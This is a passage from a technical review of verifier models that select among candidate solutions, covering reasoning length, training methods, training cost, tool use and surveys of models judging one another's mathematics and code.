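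The reasoning verifiers also chose among 32 candidates in a knockout tournament, which takes 31 comparisons. Average accuracy on MMLU-Pro, MATH and GPQA was 66.8% with the 7B verifier and 77.4% with the 32B verifier. Taking the majority of five verdicts per comparison raised these to 68.2% and 79.7%, so accuracy was still much lower with five verdicts from the 7B verifier than with one from the 32B verifier. The 32B verifier had also trained on extra synthetic comparisons, which may explain part of the difference.

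### Learning to finish a check

Reasoning models often make poor verifiers without further training because they fail to reach a verdict. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) prompted a 14B reasoning model to check solutions step by step. Its accurate checks were usually under 3,000 tokens, while inaccurate ones were especially common at 7,000–8,000 tokens. In many long checks, the model repeated itself or ran out of tokens, and in others it tried to solve the problem from scratch.

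A small amount of training largely fixed this. Khalifa and colleagues had a 32B model write sample checks and kept 1,000 that were short enough and agreed with the human step labels in PRM800K. They fine-tuned models of 1.5B to 32B parameters on these checks. Training the largest took less than five hours on one GPU. Scores for finding the first mistake in olympiad-level solutions rose at every size, and by more than 70 points at 1.5B. The 1.5B model probably learned mostly to finish its checks and state its verdict in the right format, since 1,000 examples could hardly teach it that much mathematics.

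In best-of-N selection on mathematics, the 14B verifier did at least as well as a discriminative process model trained on about 90 times as many step labels. It scored 8 points higher on 86 physics questions and 4.5 points higher on 200 programming problems, but these are differences of only about seven and nine problems.

Khalifa and colleagues lengthened the checks further by adding phrases such as "Let's verify again". The untrained judge became less accurate beyond 16,000 tokens, while the trained verifier made better use of the extra tokens. For the same token total, two or four separate checks worked about as well as one long check, and sometimes slightly better.

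In *Heimdall*, Shi and Jin (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a verifier for competition mathematics. They removed training problems whose sampled solutions were all correct or all incorrect, because the verifier could judge those by the problem's difficulty without reading the solution. During training, the verifier's accuracy in judging solutions to AIME 2024 problems rose from 62.5% to 94.5%, and its checks became longer.

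Longer checks may not have caused most of that improvement. Accuracy rose fastest early in training, when the length of the checks was fluctuating, and levelled off later, as the checks grew steadily longer. Shi and Jin did not train a version with the length held fixed, which would have separated the effect of longer checks from that of the rest of training. A majority vote over 64 checks raised accuracy on AIME 2024 to 97.5%. Shi and Jin had used AIME 2024 to choose which version of the model to keep, so the 96.0% they measured on AIME 2025 is a fairer figure.

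To select an answer, they sampled N solutions, checked each M times and gave each distinct final answer the score

r − α ln(NM) / (nM + 1)

where r is the share of checks that accepted the answer, n is the number of solutions that reached it, and α is 0.1. The subtracted term penalizes answers that have had few checks. Suppose there are 16 solutions with one check each. An answer that appears once and passes its check scores 0.86, while an answer that appears ten times and passes nine checks scores 0.87. With 16 checks per solution and the same acceptance rates, the scores are 0.97 and 0.90, so the rare answer wins.

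With 256 solutions from a 32B generator and 64 checks of each, this method solved 83.3% of AIME 2025 problems. Majority voting solved 70%, and oracle accuracy was 93.3%. Shi and Jin trained only one size of verifier, so their results do not show whether a smaller model could learn to check solutions equally well.

Developers can also improve a verifier's judgments without training it. In July 2026, *LLM-as-a-Verifier* tested three ways of doing this with Gemini 2.5 Flash, using pairs of successful and failed attempts at command-line tasks:

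- **Finer scores.** The method averages over the probabilities of all possible scores instead of taking the most likely one. If the model gives 14 a probability of 60% and 17 a probability of 40%, the score is 15.2. Increasing the number of score levels to 20 raised the share of pairs ranked correctly from 73.1% to 77.5%.
- **Repeated evaluation.** Averaging 16 evaluations instead of using one raised it from 74.7% to about 77.5%.
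- **Separate criteria.** Three separate questions about an attempt gave 75.2–76.4% individually and 78.3% when averaged.

Much of the benefit of finer scores comes from breaking ties. A judge that gave whole-number scores produced ties on 27% of pairs. Averaging 16 of its evaluations did about as well as a single evaluation with the finer score. These methods need no training, but repeated evaluations and separate criteria add computation to every selection.

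### The Aletheia testbed

*Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026) varies verifier size, reasoning length and training method in one set of experiments. Each verifier reads two to five programs written for the same problem and must pick the correct one without running any.

The problems come from programming competitions. Several language models wrote solutions in Python, C++ and Java, and the researchers ran each program on about 25 tests. They then assembled lists of two to five programs written by the same model, with exactly one program in each list passing every test. The four list lengths are equally common in the test sets, so random guessing is right (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5) / 4 = 32.1% of the time.

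The training set has 50,000 lists of programs written by weak generators, and the incorrect programs in these lists fail at least half of the tests. Four test sets use different problems from the training set, and three of them also differ from it in another way.

| Test set | Generators | Incorrect programs | Other change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out | weak | fail at least half of the tests | none |
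| Strong | larger models from the same families | fail at least half of the tests | none |
| Hard | weak | pass 70–90% of the tests | none |
| Adversarial | weak | fail at least half of the tests | misleading claims about the programs |

In the adversarial set, an incorrect program might come with a claim that an experienced developer wrote it, or a correct program with comments about a nonexistent error.

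The full training recipe uses GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. For each list, the verifier writes 16 checks, each ending in a choice of program. A check scores 1 if the choice is correct, 0 if it is wrong and −1 if the check breaks the required format. Training raises the probability of checks that score above the average of the 16 and lowers the probability of those that score below it.

Every verifier received 781 updates of 64 examples each, about one pass through the training set. The total training computation still differed between verifiers, since an update takes much more computation when the model is larger or its checks are longer.

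### Larger verifiers gain more from longer reasoning

Venkatkrishna and colleagues trained some verifiers with thinking budgets of about 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, and others that write only a short analysis. The table gives average accuracy in percent over the four test sets, with the cost of each training update in parentheses.

| Size | Short analysis | 4k budget | 8k budget | 16k budget |
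|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 35.4 ($0.59) | 37.8 ($1.21) | 42.6 ($2.49) | 44.4 ($7.81) |
| 7B | 50.1 ($2.07) | 51.3 ($3.56) | 56.8 ($7.18) | 65.1 ($15.10) |
| 14B | 54.3 ($9.46) | 62.7 ($8.56) | 68.9 ($14.90) | 80.5 ($36.99) |

Going from a short analysis to a 16k budget adds 9 points at 1.5B, 15 at 7B and 26 at 14B. However, the short-analysis verifiers start from ordinary Qwen2.5 models, while the others start from versions already trained to reason, so the first column differs from the rest in starting model as well as length.

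Larger verifiers still gained more from longer reasoning when that column is excluded. Raising the budget from 4k to 16k added 6.6 percentage points at 1.5B, 13.7 at 7B and 17.9 at 14B. It multiplied the odds of a correct choice by 1.3, 1.8 and 2.5, so the pattern does not depend on measuring gains in percentage points. The 1.5B verifier gained little beyond 8k, while the 14B verifier gained more from 8k to 16k than from 4k to 8k.

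Venkatkrishna and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at using long texts and at techniques such as backtracking. Accuracy per step could also matter. If a verifier traces a program through 100 steps with 99% accuracy on each, the whole trace is correct 37% of the time. With 99.9% accuracy per step, it is correct 90% of the time. Extra steps therefore help a more accurate model more than a less accurate one, unless the less accurate one detects its mistakes. The experiments did not test either explanation.

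The benefit of reasoning also depends on the test set. On the hard set, where the incorrect programs are nearly right, the 4k reasoning verifiers beat the short-analysis ones by 5 points at 1.5B, 8 at 7B and 10 at 14B. On the adversarial set, reasoning gave good protection against misleading claims only when the model was large and the budget long. The 7B reasoning verifier scored 8 points lower than its short-analysis counterpart, and the 1.5B one did slightly worse than chance. With a 16k budget, the 14B verifier reached 83.7%, compared with 88.0% on the held-out set.

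### Fresh checks and wrong verdicts

In the full recipe, the verifier always learns from checks it has just written (on-policy training), and it learns from both right and wrong verdicts. Venkatkrishna and colleagues removed these two features separately and together.

The offline version uses direct preference optimization (DPO). Models write all the checks before training begins, and the verifier learns to prefer checks with the right verdict over checks with the wrong one. A "batch-online" version makes four updates on each batch of new checks, so some of the checks are slightly out of date. RAFT keeps the fresh checks but trains only on those that reached the right verdict. Supervised fine-tuning trains the verifier to imitate only correct checks, all written in advance. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

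| Training method | Fresh checks | Learns from wrong verdicts | 1.5B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | yes | yes | 44.4 | 65.1 | 80.5 |
| Batch-online | partly | yes | 39.0 | 55.5 | 75.3 |
| Offline (DPO) | no | yes | 21.1 | 55.9 | 73.9 |
| Right verdicts only (RAFT) | yes | no | 32.3 | 52.7 | 67.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | no | no | 18.7 | 39.9 | 58.6 |

Learning from wrong verdicts added 12 to 13 points at every model size. Without wrong verdicts, training also became less stable in larger models, whose rewards stopped rising and sometimes fell. RAFT also needed a limit on the number of correct checks per list, because easy lists produce more of them than difficult lists and can dominate the training data. At 14B, a limit of five raised RAFT's accuracy from 51.2% to 67.2%.

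On-policy training seems to matter much more for small verifiers than for large ones. The gap between offline training and the full recipe is 23 points at 1.5B, 9 at 7B and 7 at 14B. Venkatkrishna and colleagues conclude that on-policy training contributes most to performance in small verifiers, while thinking contributes most in large ones.

The accuracy figures count unfinished checks as wrong, which complicates this conclusion. At 1.5B, the offline verifier gave a readable verdict only 43% of the time, compared with 99% for the full recipe. Dividing accuracy by the share of readable verdicts gives 49% for the offline verifier and 45% for the full recipe at 1.5B, and 74% and 84% at 14B. These figures are rough because a verifier may finish mostly the easier lists. Still, they suggest that on-policy training taught the smallest model mainly to finish its checks and taught the largest one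 to judge better.

Unreadable verdicts also lower the full recipe's score on the hard set, which contains nearly correct programs. At 14B, the full recipe scored 66.8% there and offline training 67.6%, but the full recipe gave readable verdicts only 90% of the time, against 99% for offline training. Among readable verdicts, the full recipe was right about 74% of the time and the offline verifier 68%, so fresh checks may still help with these programs.

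### Repeated sampling

In *Aletheia*, having the verifier judge each list several times and taking its most common choice only modestly made up for using less compute in training. At every size, verifiers trained only on right verdicts were less accurate with eight votes than the full recipe with one. With eight votes, the offline 7B verifier overtook the batch-online one but was still less accurate than the full recipe with one vote. Short-analysis verifiers hardly improved with more votes.

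As with Iyengar's judges, voting over extra verdicts corrects only the mistakes that vary from one check to the next. Changing which program the verifier usually prefers requires training. Voting helped the offline 1.5B verifier an unusual amount because extra attempts made it more likely that at least one would finish.

Shi and Jin found a similar limit in mathematics. Accuracy levelled off as they added checks, and they attribute the remaining failures to biases in the model. Judging whether longer or repeated checks are worth the extra compute requires separate comparisons at equal inference compute.

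### Comparisons at equal training cost

Three of the verifiers in *Aletheia* cost between 7 and 8 dollars per training update. Their accuracies, in percent, are very different.

| Verifier | Cost per update | Held-out | Strong | Hard | Adversarial | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, full recipe, 16k budget | $7.81 | 49.6 | 46.1 | 40.7 | 41.0 | 44.4 |
| 7B, on-policy, 8k budget | $7.18 | 65.0 | 57.0 | 53.2 | 52.0 | 56.8 |
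| 14B, offline | $7.09 | 82.6 | 74.4 | 67.6 | 71.1 | 73.9 |

The largest model, trained with the cheapest method, scores highest on every test set and beats the 7B verifier by 14 to 19 points. At this price, a developer does better with a larger model and a cheaper training method. Size, budget and method all vary in this comparison, so other pairs of runs are needed to separate their effects.

Comparing only the offline verifiers separates the effect of size from that of training method. The 1.5B verifier costs $5.95 per update and is 21.1% accurate, the 7B costs $6.40 and is 55.9% accurate, and the 14B costs $7.09 and is 73.9% accurate. The costs are similar because they all include the same large expense of generating the offline checks. A developer who already has such checks would pay less, and the larger models would then cost more relative to the smaller ones.

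In two comparisons at similar training cost, the larger verifier scored higher with half the thinking budget of the smaller one. At about 15 dollars per update, the 14B verifier with an 8k budget scored 68.9% and the 7B verifier with a 16k budget scored 65.1%. Most of that difference comes from the hard set, where the larger model led by 8.6 points. At 7 to 8 dollars, the 7B verifier with an 8k budget beat the 1.5B verifier with a 16k budget by 12.4 points.

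Verifiers of the same size can score differently depending on how they are trained. The 14B verifier trained on-policy with a 4k budget cost $8.56 per update and scored 62.7%, about 11 points below the cheaper offline version. At 7B, the offline version ($6.40) and the on-policy version with an 8k budget ($7.18) scored within a point of each other.

The full recipe at 14B is the most accurate overall, but it costs 5.2 times as much as offline training, or about $29,000 instead of $5,500 over 781 updates. It gains 5.5 points on the held-out set, 9.3 on programs by stronger generators and 12.6 on the adversarial set. The expense is therefore easiest to justify when the verifier will face unfamiliar generators or attempts to mislead it. The 7B short-analysis verifier suits a small budget, since it costs $2.07 per update and still beats the 1.5B full recipe by almost 6 points.

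These costs assume a price of $10.60 per hour for each H200 GPU. They also seem to depend on how efficiently each run used the hardware, since the 14B short-analysis verifier cost more per update than the 14B verifier with a 4k budget. For the 1.5B verifier, one update with a 16k budget cost as much as six with a 4k budget, but every run stopped after 781 updates, so the experiments do not show what a cheaper recipe could achieve with longer training.

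### Whether the results apply to other tasks

The starting model can matter as much as size. When Venkatkrishna and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with Olmo3, a 7B model from another family, the full recipe reached 76.1%, 11 points more than the Qwen-based model of the same size and 2 points more than the offline 14B verifier. Long reasoning was again the most valuable part of the recipe, but training on correct verdicts alone slightly outperformed offline training, the reverse of the Qwen result. All other comparisons come from one model family, and each configuration was trained only once, so small differences between recipes may be due to chance.

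The task is also easier in some ways than ordinary best-of-N selection. The verifier is told that exactly one program is correct, so it can succeed by ruling out the others. A verifier that scores candidates one at a time cannot do this. In practice, all the candidates may also be wrong. The programs average only about 200 tokens, so five fit easily into one prompt. With dozens of long solutions, the verifier would need to run a tournament or score each solution separately. In the researchers' best-of-16 test, the differences between verifiers were much smaller.

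Long reasoning may also help more with predicting what a program does than with other kinds of judgment, because the verifier can trace the program line by line. In *Reward Reasoning Model*, reasoning made the 32B judge less accurate on both chat categories. The finding that larger verifiers gain more from longer reasoning is therefore best supported for tasks where careful step-by-step checking can determine the answer.

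## Experiments with verifiers that run code and other tools

The verifiers in *Aletheia* had to work out what a program does by tracing it in words. A verifier with a tool can run the program instead. It writes a request, usually a short Python script, and separate software carries it out and adds the output to the verifier's input.

A verifier that can run code does not need to do arithmetic correctly itself, but it must write a script that tests the right thing and interpret the output. Tools could therefore narrow the gap between small and large verifiers if the small ones can write adequate scripts.

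### Arithmetic with small verifiers

*T1* (Kang, Jeong and Cho, 2025) first tested how well Llama models with 1B and 3B parameters could check sums and differences of three to ten three-digit numbers. Half of the stated results were wrong, by up to 5%. The 1B model's accuracy dropped sharply as the calculations got longer, while the 3B model's stayed stable. Most of the drop disappeared when the 1B model wrote a script to check the calculation.

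Kang and colleagues explain this by arguing that small models cannot memorize enough arithmetic. Suppose a verifier must judge statements of the form a + b = c, where a and b are whole numbers below M. There are about 2M³ such statements, or two billion for M = 1,000. They use an earlier theorem about memorization to argue that a nearly optimal learner must store an amount of information about its training data that grows at least as fast as M³. A learner with a tool that adds correctly does not need to store any of this information.

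This bound applies to a learner that treats every sum as a separate fact. A model that had learned the short rule for addition could store far less. The result for tool use also assumes that the model already uses the tool correctly. Kang and colleagues present the theory as a conceptual illustration, so the evidence for tools comes from their experiments.

In these experiments, the same small model serves as generator and verifier, with separate fine-tuning for each verification task. After it has written 64 solutions to a problem, selection works in four steps:

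1. The model writes four Python scripts to check each solution. Each script prints True or False.
2. The system discards a solution unless at least one script prints True.
3. A reward model of the same size scores the remaining solutions. It is either a generative verifier that averages eight written checks or a process reward model.
4. The system chooses an answer by score-weighted voting.

In one problem, half of 3x − 9 equals x + 37. A candidate solution doubled 37 to get 374 and concluded that x is 383 instead of 83. The generative verifier approved every step. The script caught the error by solving the equation again with an algebra library, comparing the result with 383 and printing False.

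The table shows accuracy in percent with the generative verifier.

| Model | Test set | Majority voting | Verifier alone | Verifier and tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, 360M | MATH-500 | 5.8 | 7.0 | 10.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | MATH-500 | 42.8 | 44.6 | 47.2 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | MATH-500 | 45.8 | 45.4 | 50.6 |
| SmolLM2, 360M | GSM8K | 28.5 | 31.4 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | GSM8K | 61.7 | 66.0 | 68.3 |
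| Llama 3.2, 1B | GSM8K | 69.5 | 71.9 | 74.6 |

Extra computation does not explain these gains. When Kang and colleagues gave the 1B model a second round of checking without a tool, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose only from 45.4% to 46.0%, whereas it reached 50.6% with the tool. The scripts are also shorter than the written checks, at 611 tokens per solution compared with 4,431.

The tool works mainly by reducing false positives. The precision and recall that Kang and colleagues report for the 1B verifier on MATH-500 imply that its false positive rate fell from about 18% to 8%. Its true positive rate fell only from 78% to 74%, so t / f rose from 4.3 to 8.9. Faulty scripts caused some of the loss in true positives. One script printed False because it compared two algebraic expressions that were equal but written differently.

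A 1B verifier with the tool beat an 8B verifier without it on MATH-500. Larger verifiers also gained from the 1B model's scripts, but by less. Model size seems to have little effect on how well a model writes the scripts. The verdicts of scripts written by 1B, 3B and 8B models agreed with those of their teacher, GPT-4o mini, 77%, 80% and 79% of the time, respectively.

The tool helped most in algebra, number theory, and counting and probability. It lowered accuracy in geometry and on the hardest of the five difficulty levels in MATH-500. The hard part of such problems is often setting up the calculation, and a script helps only if the model has set it up correctly.

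### Checking a solution from both ends

T1 runs its scripts before the written check begins. In *AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), the verifier decides during the check when to run code. It checks each solution twice, once as a "forward agent" and once as a "backward agent", which are the same language model with different instructions:

1. **Planning.** The forward agent lists the steps to check in order, from the problem to the answer. The backward agent starts from the answer and lists what must be true for it to be right, including the conditions in the problem.
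2. **Validation.** Each agent works through its list. When it needs a calculation, it writes Python code and stops, and the system runs the code and returns the output. An agent can do this up to three times.
3. **Verdict.** Each agent reviews its findings and writes "True" or "False". Its score is the probability it gives to "True".
4. **Selection.** The system averages the two agents' scores for each candidate and returns the candidate with the highest average.

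The backward agent is meant to catch answers that follow from the solution's steps but do not fit the problem, such as a negative length.

Zhang, Fu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 15,000 sample checks with correct verdicts. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on 50,000 more samples, with a reward of +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. For each test problem, the verifier chose among up to 128 solutions from a 7B generator.

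With 128 candidates on MATH-500, the trained verifier reached 79.0%. The original Qwen3-4B, prompted to judge solutions, reached 72.4%, and a 7B process reward model reached 70.2%. The process reward model was better on GSM8K, at 95.4% against 93.3%. The paper emphasizes a 25-point lead over an 8B outcome reward model on MATH-500. That model learned from preferences how to score responses, so the gap is weak evidence about the value of tools.

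Larger verifiers did better, as this table of accuracy in percent shows. Gaokao 2023 is a set of problems from Chinese university entrance exams.

| Verifier size | MATH-500, N = 32 | MATH-500, N = 64 | MATH-500, N = 128 | Gaokao 2023, N = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 59.8 | 63.2 | 62.2 | 43.1 |
| 1.7B | 64.8 | 67.4 | 68.0 | 48.3 |
| 4B | 73.8 | 76.2 | 79.0 | 57.4 |

At N = 128 on MATH-500, accuracy rises by 5.8 points when the verifier grows from 0.6B to 1.7B, and by another 11.0 points from 1.7B to 4B. The paper describes all three verifiers as untrained, but the 4B figures are identical to those of the trained verifier in the paper's main results, so the second increase may reflect training as well as size. In a separate comparison on Gaokao 2023, an untrained 4B verifier that followed the same procedure beat the original Qwen3-4B by at most 2.6 points, while the trained one beat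 it by 5.5 points at N = 128.

Running code accounted for less than half of the improvement over the original model. Without Python, the verifier reached 77.4% on MATH-500 at N = 128, and Python added 1.6 points, or eight problems. On Gaokao 2023, accuracy was 51.9% for the original model, 55.1% for the verifier without Python and 57.4% with it.

These tests give a rough estimate of what the tool adds, but they don't separate the effects of training, the two-agent procedure and extra tokens. The full procedure uses 8,349 tokens per check, compared with 2,560 for the original model. Zhang, Fu and colleagues also found that averaging more checks per solution improved selection, so the original model might have narrowed the gap with the same number of tokens. T1 has the better control because it compares a second check with and without a tool.

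The verifier ran code an average of 1.6 times when its verdict was correct and 1.3 times when it was wrong. It ran no code for at least half of the wrong verdicts. Solutions that are easy to test with code may also be easier to judge in general, so running more code would not necessarily have corrected those verdicts.

### Choosing among programs by running them

When the candidates are programs, the verifier can run them. This shows what each program outputs but not whether the output is right, and finding the right output for a new input can be as hard as solving the original problem. Execution-based voting avoids this by comparing the candidates with each other. The system runs every program on the same inputs and, for each input, groups the programs that give the same output. Every program in the largest group gets one vote, and the system selects the program with the most votes.

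Suppose five programs should find the largest sum of one or more consecutive numbers in a list. Three are correct, and two wrongly return 0 when every number is negative. For the list 3, −1, 4, all five return 6, so the vote does not distinguish them. For −2, −5, the correct programs return −2 and the others return 0, so the correct programs win the vote. If three of the five had shared the mistake, the wrong programs would have won on this input, as in majority voting on answers.

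Random inputs rarely expose such a mistake. If each number is equally likely to be positive or negative, a random list of 20 numbers will be all negative about once in a million tries.

In *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 30B verifier to look for inputs on which two programs give different outputs. The verifier receives a problem and two candidate programs, runs code over several turns to explore how they behave, and then writes a small program that generates an input. It learned first from about 60,000 successful attempts by a 235B model and then through reinforcement learning. The reward was 1 if the two programs gave different outputs, regardless of which was correct, 0 if they gave the same output, and −1 if the input was missing or broke the problem's rules.

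To select a program, the system repeatedly picks two candidates at random and has the verifier generate an input for them. It then runs all the candidates on all the inputs and counts the votes. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on five sets of competitive programming problems, with 64 candidates from a 30B generator and 512 inputs per problem. The reward model has 8B parameters and scores programs without running them.

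| Test set | Random pick | Reward model | Voting, random inputs | Voting, learned inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USACO | 62.8 | 61.9 | 70.2 | 74.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 66.2 | 68.0 | 70.4 | 73.7 |
| OJBench | 28.9 | 29.3 | 34.1 | 34.9 |
| ICPC-Eval | 16.6 | 13.6 | 22.2 | 25.8 |
| Codeforces | 33.2 | 32.8 | 40.1 | 46.4 |

When a 235B model wrote the candidates, learned inputs also beat random ones on all five sets, by 1.5 to 5.5 points. Some of the sets are small, and the 6.3-point lead on Codeforces amounts to four of its 64 problems, but learned inputs did better in all ten comparisons. Both methods used the same number of inputs, but the trained verifier used more computation because it reasons and runs code before producing each input.

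Ma and colleagues also ran the vote on the benchmarks' own test inputs, without using the correct outputs. On USACO, 16 of these inputs worked much better than 64 random ones. Learned inputs did better than the benchmark's inputs on USACO and slightly worse on LiveCodeBench and OJBench. The benchmark inputs have an advantage because the same tests decide which programs count as correct.

Training mattered more than size for finding good inputs. With 64 inputs per problem and candidates from the 235B generator, an untrained 30B verifier reached 78.8% on LiveCodeBench, an untrained 235B verifier 79.5%, and the trained 30B verifier 82.4%. On OJBench the figures were 43.3%, 43.2% and 47.3%, in the same order. The trained 30B verifier still benefited from the larger one, which wrote the examples for the first stage of its training.

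### How weak tests produce false positives

A test can expose a faulty program only if its input triggers the fault. If a program is wrong on a share q of possible inputs, it passes k random tests with probability (1 − q)^k. A program wrong on 1% of inputs passes 20 random tests 82% of the time, and one wrong on 0.1% passes 100 tests 90% of the time. Any faulty program that passes can be selected instead of a correct one. Running the same tests again does not help, because an ordinary program gives the same output for the same input. A single well-chosen input can expose a fault that hundreds of random ones miss.

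The tests that benchmarks use to define correctness have the same weakness. In one problem, a program must repeatedly remove two neighboring numbers from a list, score the difference between them, and find the largest possible total. Ma and colleagues found two programs that passed all of the benchmark's tests but disagreed on the list 98, 77, 2, 86, 25, 79, 96. One returned the correct answer, 159, while the other returned 167 because it did not fully enforce the rule that the numbers must be neighbors.

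The benchmark counts both programs as correct, so a verifier gets no credit for preferring the first. The same thing happens when a mathematical solution reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning.

Tests can also cause false negatives when a language model writes both the inputs and the expected outputs, because a wrong expected output makes the test reject correct programs. Ma and colleagues found that, with 64 candidates, one such method, CodeRM, did worse than voting on random inputs in seven of ten comparisons, even though the random inputs came with no expected outputs.

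### Tool outputs in software repair

A coding agent repairs software in many steps, such as reading a file, editing it and running tests. In *SWE-VERIFIER*, Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) trained a 4B verifier to choose among possible next actions instead of among finished repairs. The verifier first scores the agent's proposed action. If the score is below a threshold, the agent proposes alternatives and the verifier picks one.

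This verifier judges each action before it runs, so it never has that action's output. Tool outputs played a role only in training. Zou and colleagues ran the possible actions at each step and gave the results to a stronger model, GPT-5.6, to score the actions. The 4B verifier then learned to predict the results and scores without being given the outputs. The method therefore uses tools to train a skill into the verifier's weights, whereas T1 relies on a tool for a skill the verifier would otherwise need to learn.

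On SWE-bench Verified, the best version of the verifier raised the share of issues resolved from 75.5% to 77.2% for one agent, MiniMax-M2.7, and from 72.6% to 74.3% for another, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. An untrained verifier of the same size reached 76.9% and 73.6%, so training added only 0.3 and 0.7 points, less than the variation between runs. The clearer benefit of training was that the verifier intervened less often, at about 3.5% of steps instead of 8–13%.

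Having the verifier intervene more often did not help. On a subset of 202 issues, MiniMax-M2.7 resolved 68.5% on its own. With one trained version of the verifier, the model resolved 72.3% when the verifier intervened at 0.5% of steps and 67.2% when it intervened at every step.

The paper compares judges with and without access to tool outputs on a single decision. The agent was working on a function that mistook addresses of Mercurial repositories for Git ones (Mercurial and Git are version control systems). The best next action was to reproduce the reported failure before editing anything. A judge that did not see the outputs chose an action that made visible progress on the Mercurial addresses. A judge that saw the outputs chose a different action, but overlooked the requirement that GitHub addresses without ".git" must still work. Only a judge that saw the outputs and wrote a checklist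 of requirements chose correctly.

This example shows one way outputs can fail to help, but not how often they do help. An output covers only the cases that ran, so the judge must still work out which other cases matter.

### Mechanical checks and other evidence

A tool should help most when an error changes something that a program can compute or compare, such as a product, the solution to an equation or the output of code. It helps less when the verifier has misunderstood the problem, because its script will contain the same misunderstanding. In the pencil problem, a script that computes (60 − 14) / 2 would print 23, so the verifier would reject the tidy but wrong answer of 16. If the verifier forgot to divide by 2, its script would print 46, and it would approve the four candidates that made the same mistake.

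Tools that only gather more evidence have helped less. *Selecting or Solving?* tested tools that zoom in on a video, crop it, fetch particular frames or locate objects. It mostly tested them with the generator, whose oracle accuracy on 500 questions did not change. When a strong verifier, Muse Spark 1.1, used the same tools, its accuracy fell by 2.6 points, which was not statistically significant. This result comes from one verifier and one benchmark, so it does not rule out small gains or gains on other tasks. Showing a weaker verifier 64 frames instead of 48 also made no significant difference on either of two benchmarks.

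A Python interpreter returns a result that the verifier only has to compare with the candidate's. A zoomed-in frame gives the verifier more to interpret, so it does not help if the verifier misinterprets it.

Looking up facts falls between these two cases. Kang and colleagues adapted their method to health, economics and history questions from MMLU-Pro. The system retrieved three Wikipedia abstracts for each solution, and the 1B model checked the solution's factual claims against them. This generally improved selection, but the results were unstable because the abstracts varied in usefulness. Accuracy rose significantly when GPT-4o wrote a reference document for each question instead. This result shows what the verifier could do with ideal search results, but the documents also gave it knowledge from a much larger model.

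## Surveys of existing models used as verifiers

Training verifiers is expensive, so most training experiments cover only a few models and tasks. Surveys cover many more because they use existing models. Researchers prompt these models to write solutions and judge one another's work, then look for patterns across pairs of solver and verifier.

### Problem difficulty and generator strength

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues used 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, plus GPT-4o, as both generators and verifiers. Their 4,444 problems came from 12 benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge and natural-language reasoning. Each generator wrote 64 solutions per problem. Each verifier judged eight of them, half correct and half incorrect where possible, by writing an explanation and then a verdict. A problem counted as easy if the 15 models usually solved it.

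Verifiers accepted more of the correct solutions when problems were easier, but they did not consistently reject more of the incorrect ones. This is probably because a verifier often solves the problem itself and compares answers, so its own mistakes lead it to reject correct solutions. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colors. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. Two of Bob's six balls are the same color, and the bags match if he picks either one, so the probability is 1/3. GPT-4o calculated 1/5 and rejected a 3B model's correct solution. On hard problems, 39% of GPT-4o's wrong rejections contained a mistake of this kind.

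Stronger generators' errors were harder to catch. On mathematics problems that every generator sometimes got wrong, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. Weak generators often contradict themselves. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, correctly classified the sum of an even prime and an odd prime as odd, then counted that case among the even sums and concluded that an even sum was certain. A strong generator is more likely to miss a case early and then reason consistently.

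Iyengar found the same pattern using unit tests as the verifier. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), which compared the explanations of seven models, also found that wrong answers on GSM8K were harder to judge when they came from frontier models than from smaller ones, while correct answers were about equally easy to judge. Mistakes in the reference answers may explain some of this effect, because a verifier that accepts a strong model's correct answer seems to have missed an error if the reference answer is wrong.

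Both patterns reported by Zhou and colleagues held for a 235B verifier, two other prompts and two reasoning models. The only difference was that the reasoning models also caught more errors when problems were easier.

### When a stronger verifier helps

Models that solved more problems were generally better verifiers. Zhou and colleagues measured verification performance with balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct solutions accepted and the share of incorrect solutions rejected. The correlation was strongest on problems of medium difficulty, where it exceeded 0.9.

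On hard mathematics problems, a model's ability to solve the problems made little difference to how well it verified solutions. Qwen3-32B solved about 60% of one group of these problems and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet both had a balanced accuracy of around 70% as verifiers. On the easiest problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly everything, but their balanced accuracies differed by about 10 percentage points. Evidently, a model that can solve a problem may still miss a subtle error in a solution it didn't write.

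Some verifiers did worse than chance on hard multiple-choice questions. Suppose a question has three options and the verifier always picks a wrong one. If it accepts only solutions that match its own answer, it rejects every correct solution and accepts half of the incorrect ones, assuming they are evenly split between the two wrong options. Its balanced accuracy is then 25%, compared with 50% for guessing.

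To estimate the practical benefit, Zhou and colleagues had a verifier filter 64 solutions per problem and measured what share of the accepted solutions were correct. This gives the accuracy of choosing an accepted solution at random, not of choosing the top-scoring one. If a verifier accepts 40 solutions and 30 are correct, the problem contributes 75%, although a majority vote among those 40 would give the right answer. The measure therefore can't show how much a verifier would add to majority voting.

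By this measure, GPT-4o was little better than Qwen2.5-7B on very easy problems, on very hard problems and with strong generators, but neither verifier helped much in these cases, with gains of about 10 points at most. In natural-language reasoning, both rejected fewer than half of the strongest generator's wrong answers. The 7B model rejected more of them than GPT-4o, but GPT-4o had a slightly higher balanced accuracy because it accepted more correct answers. GPT-4o was clearly better on problems slightly easier than the hardest group.

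The plateau on hard problems may not apply to newer models. Zhou and colleagues say it occurs because even their best verifiers solved at most about 60% of these problems. Newer models can solve much harder problems, so their results on these may resemble the survey's results on medium-difficulty problems.

### Sharing a verifier between weak and strong generators

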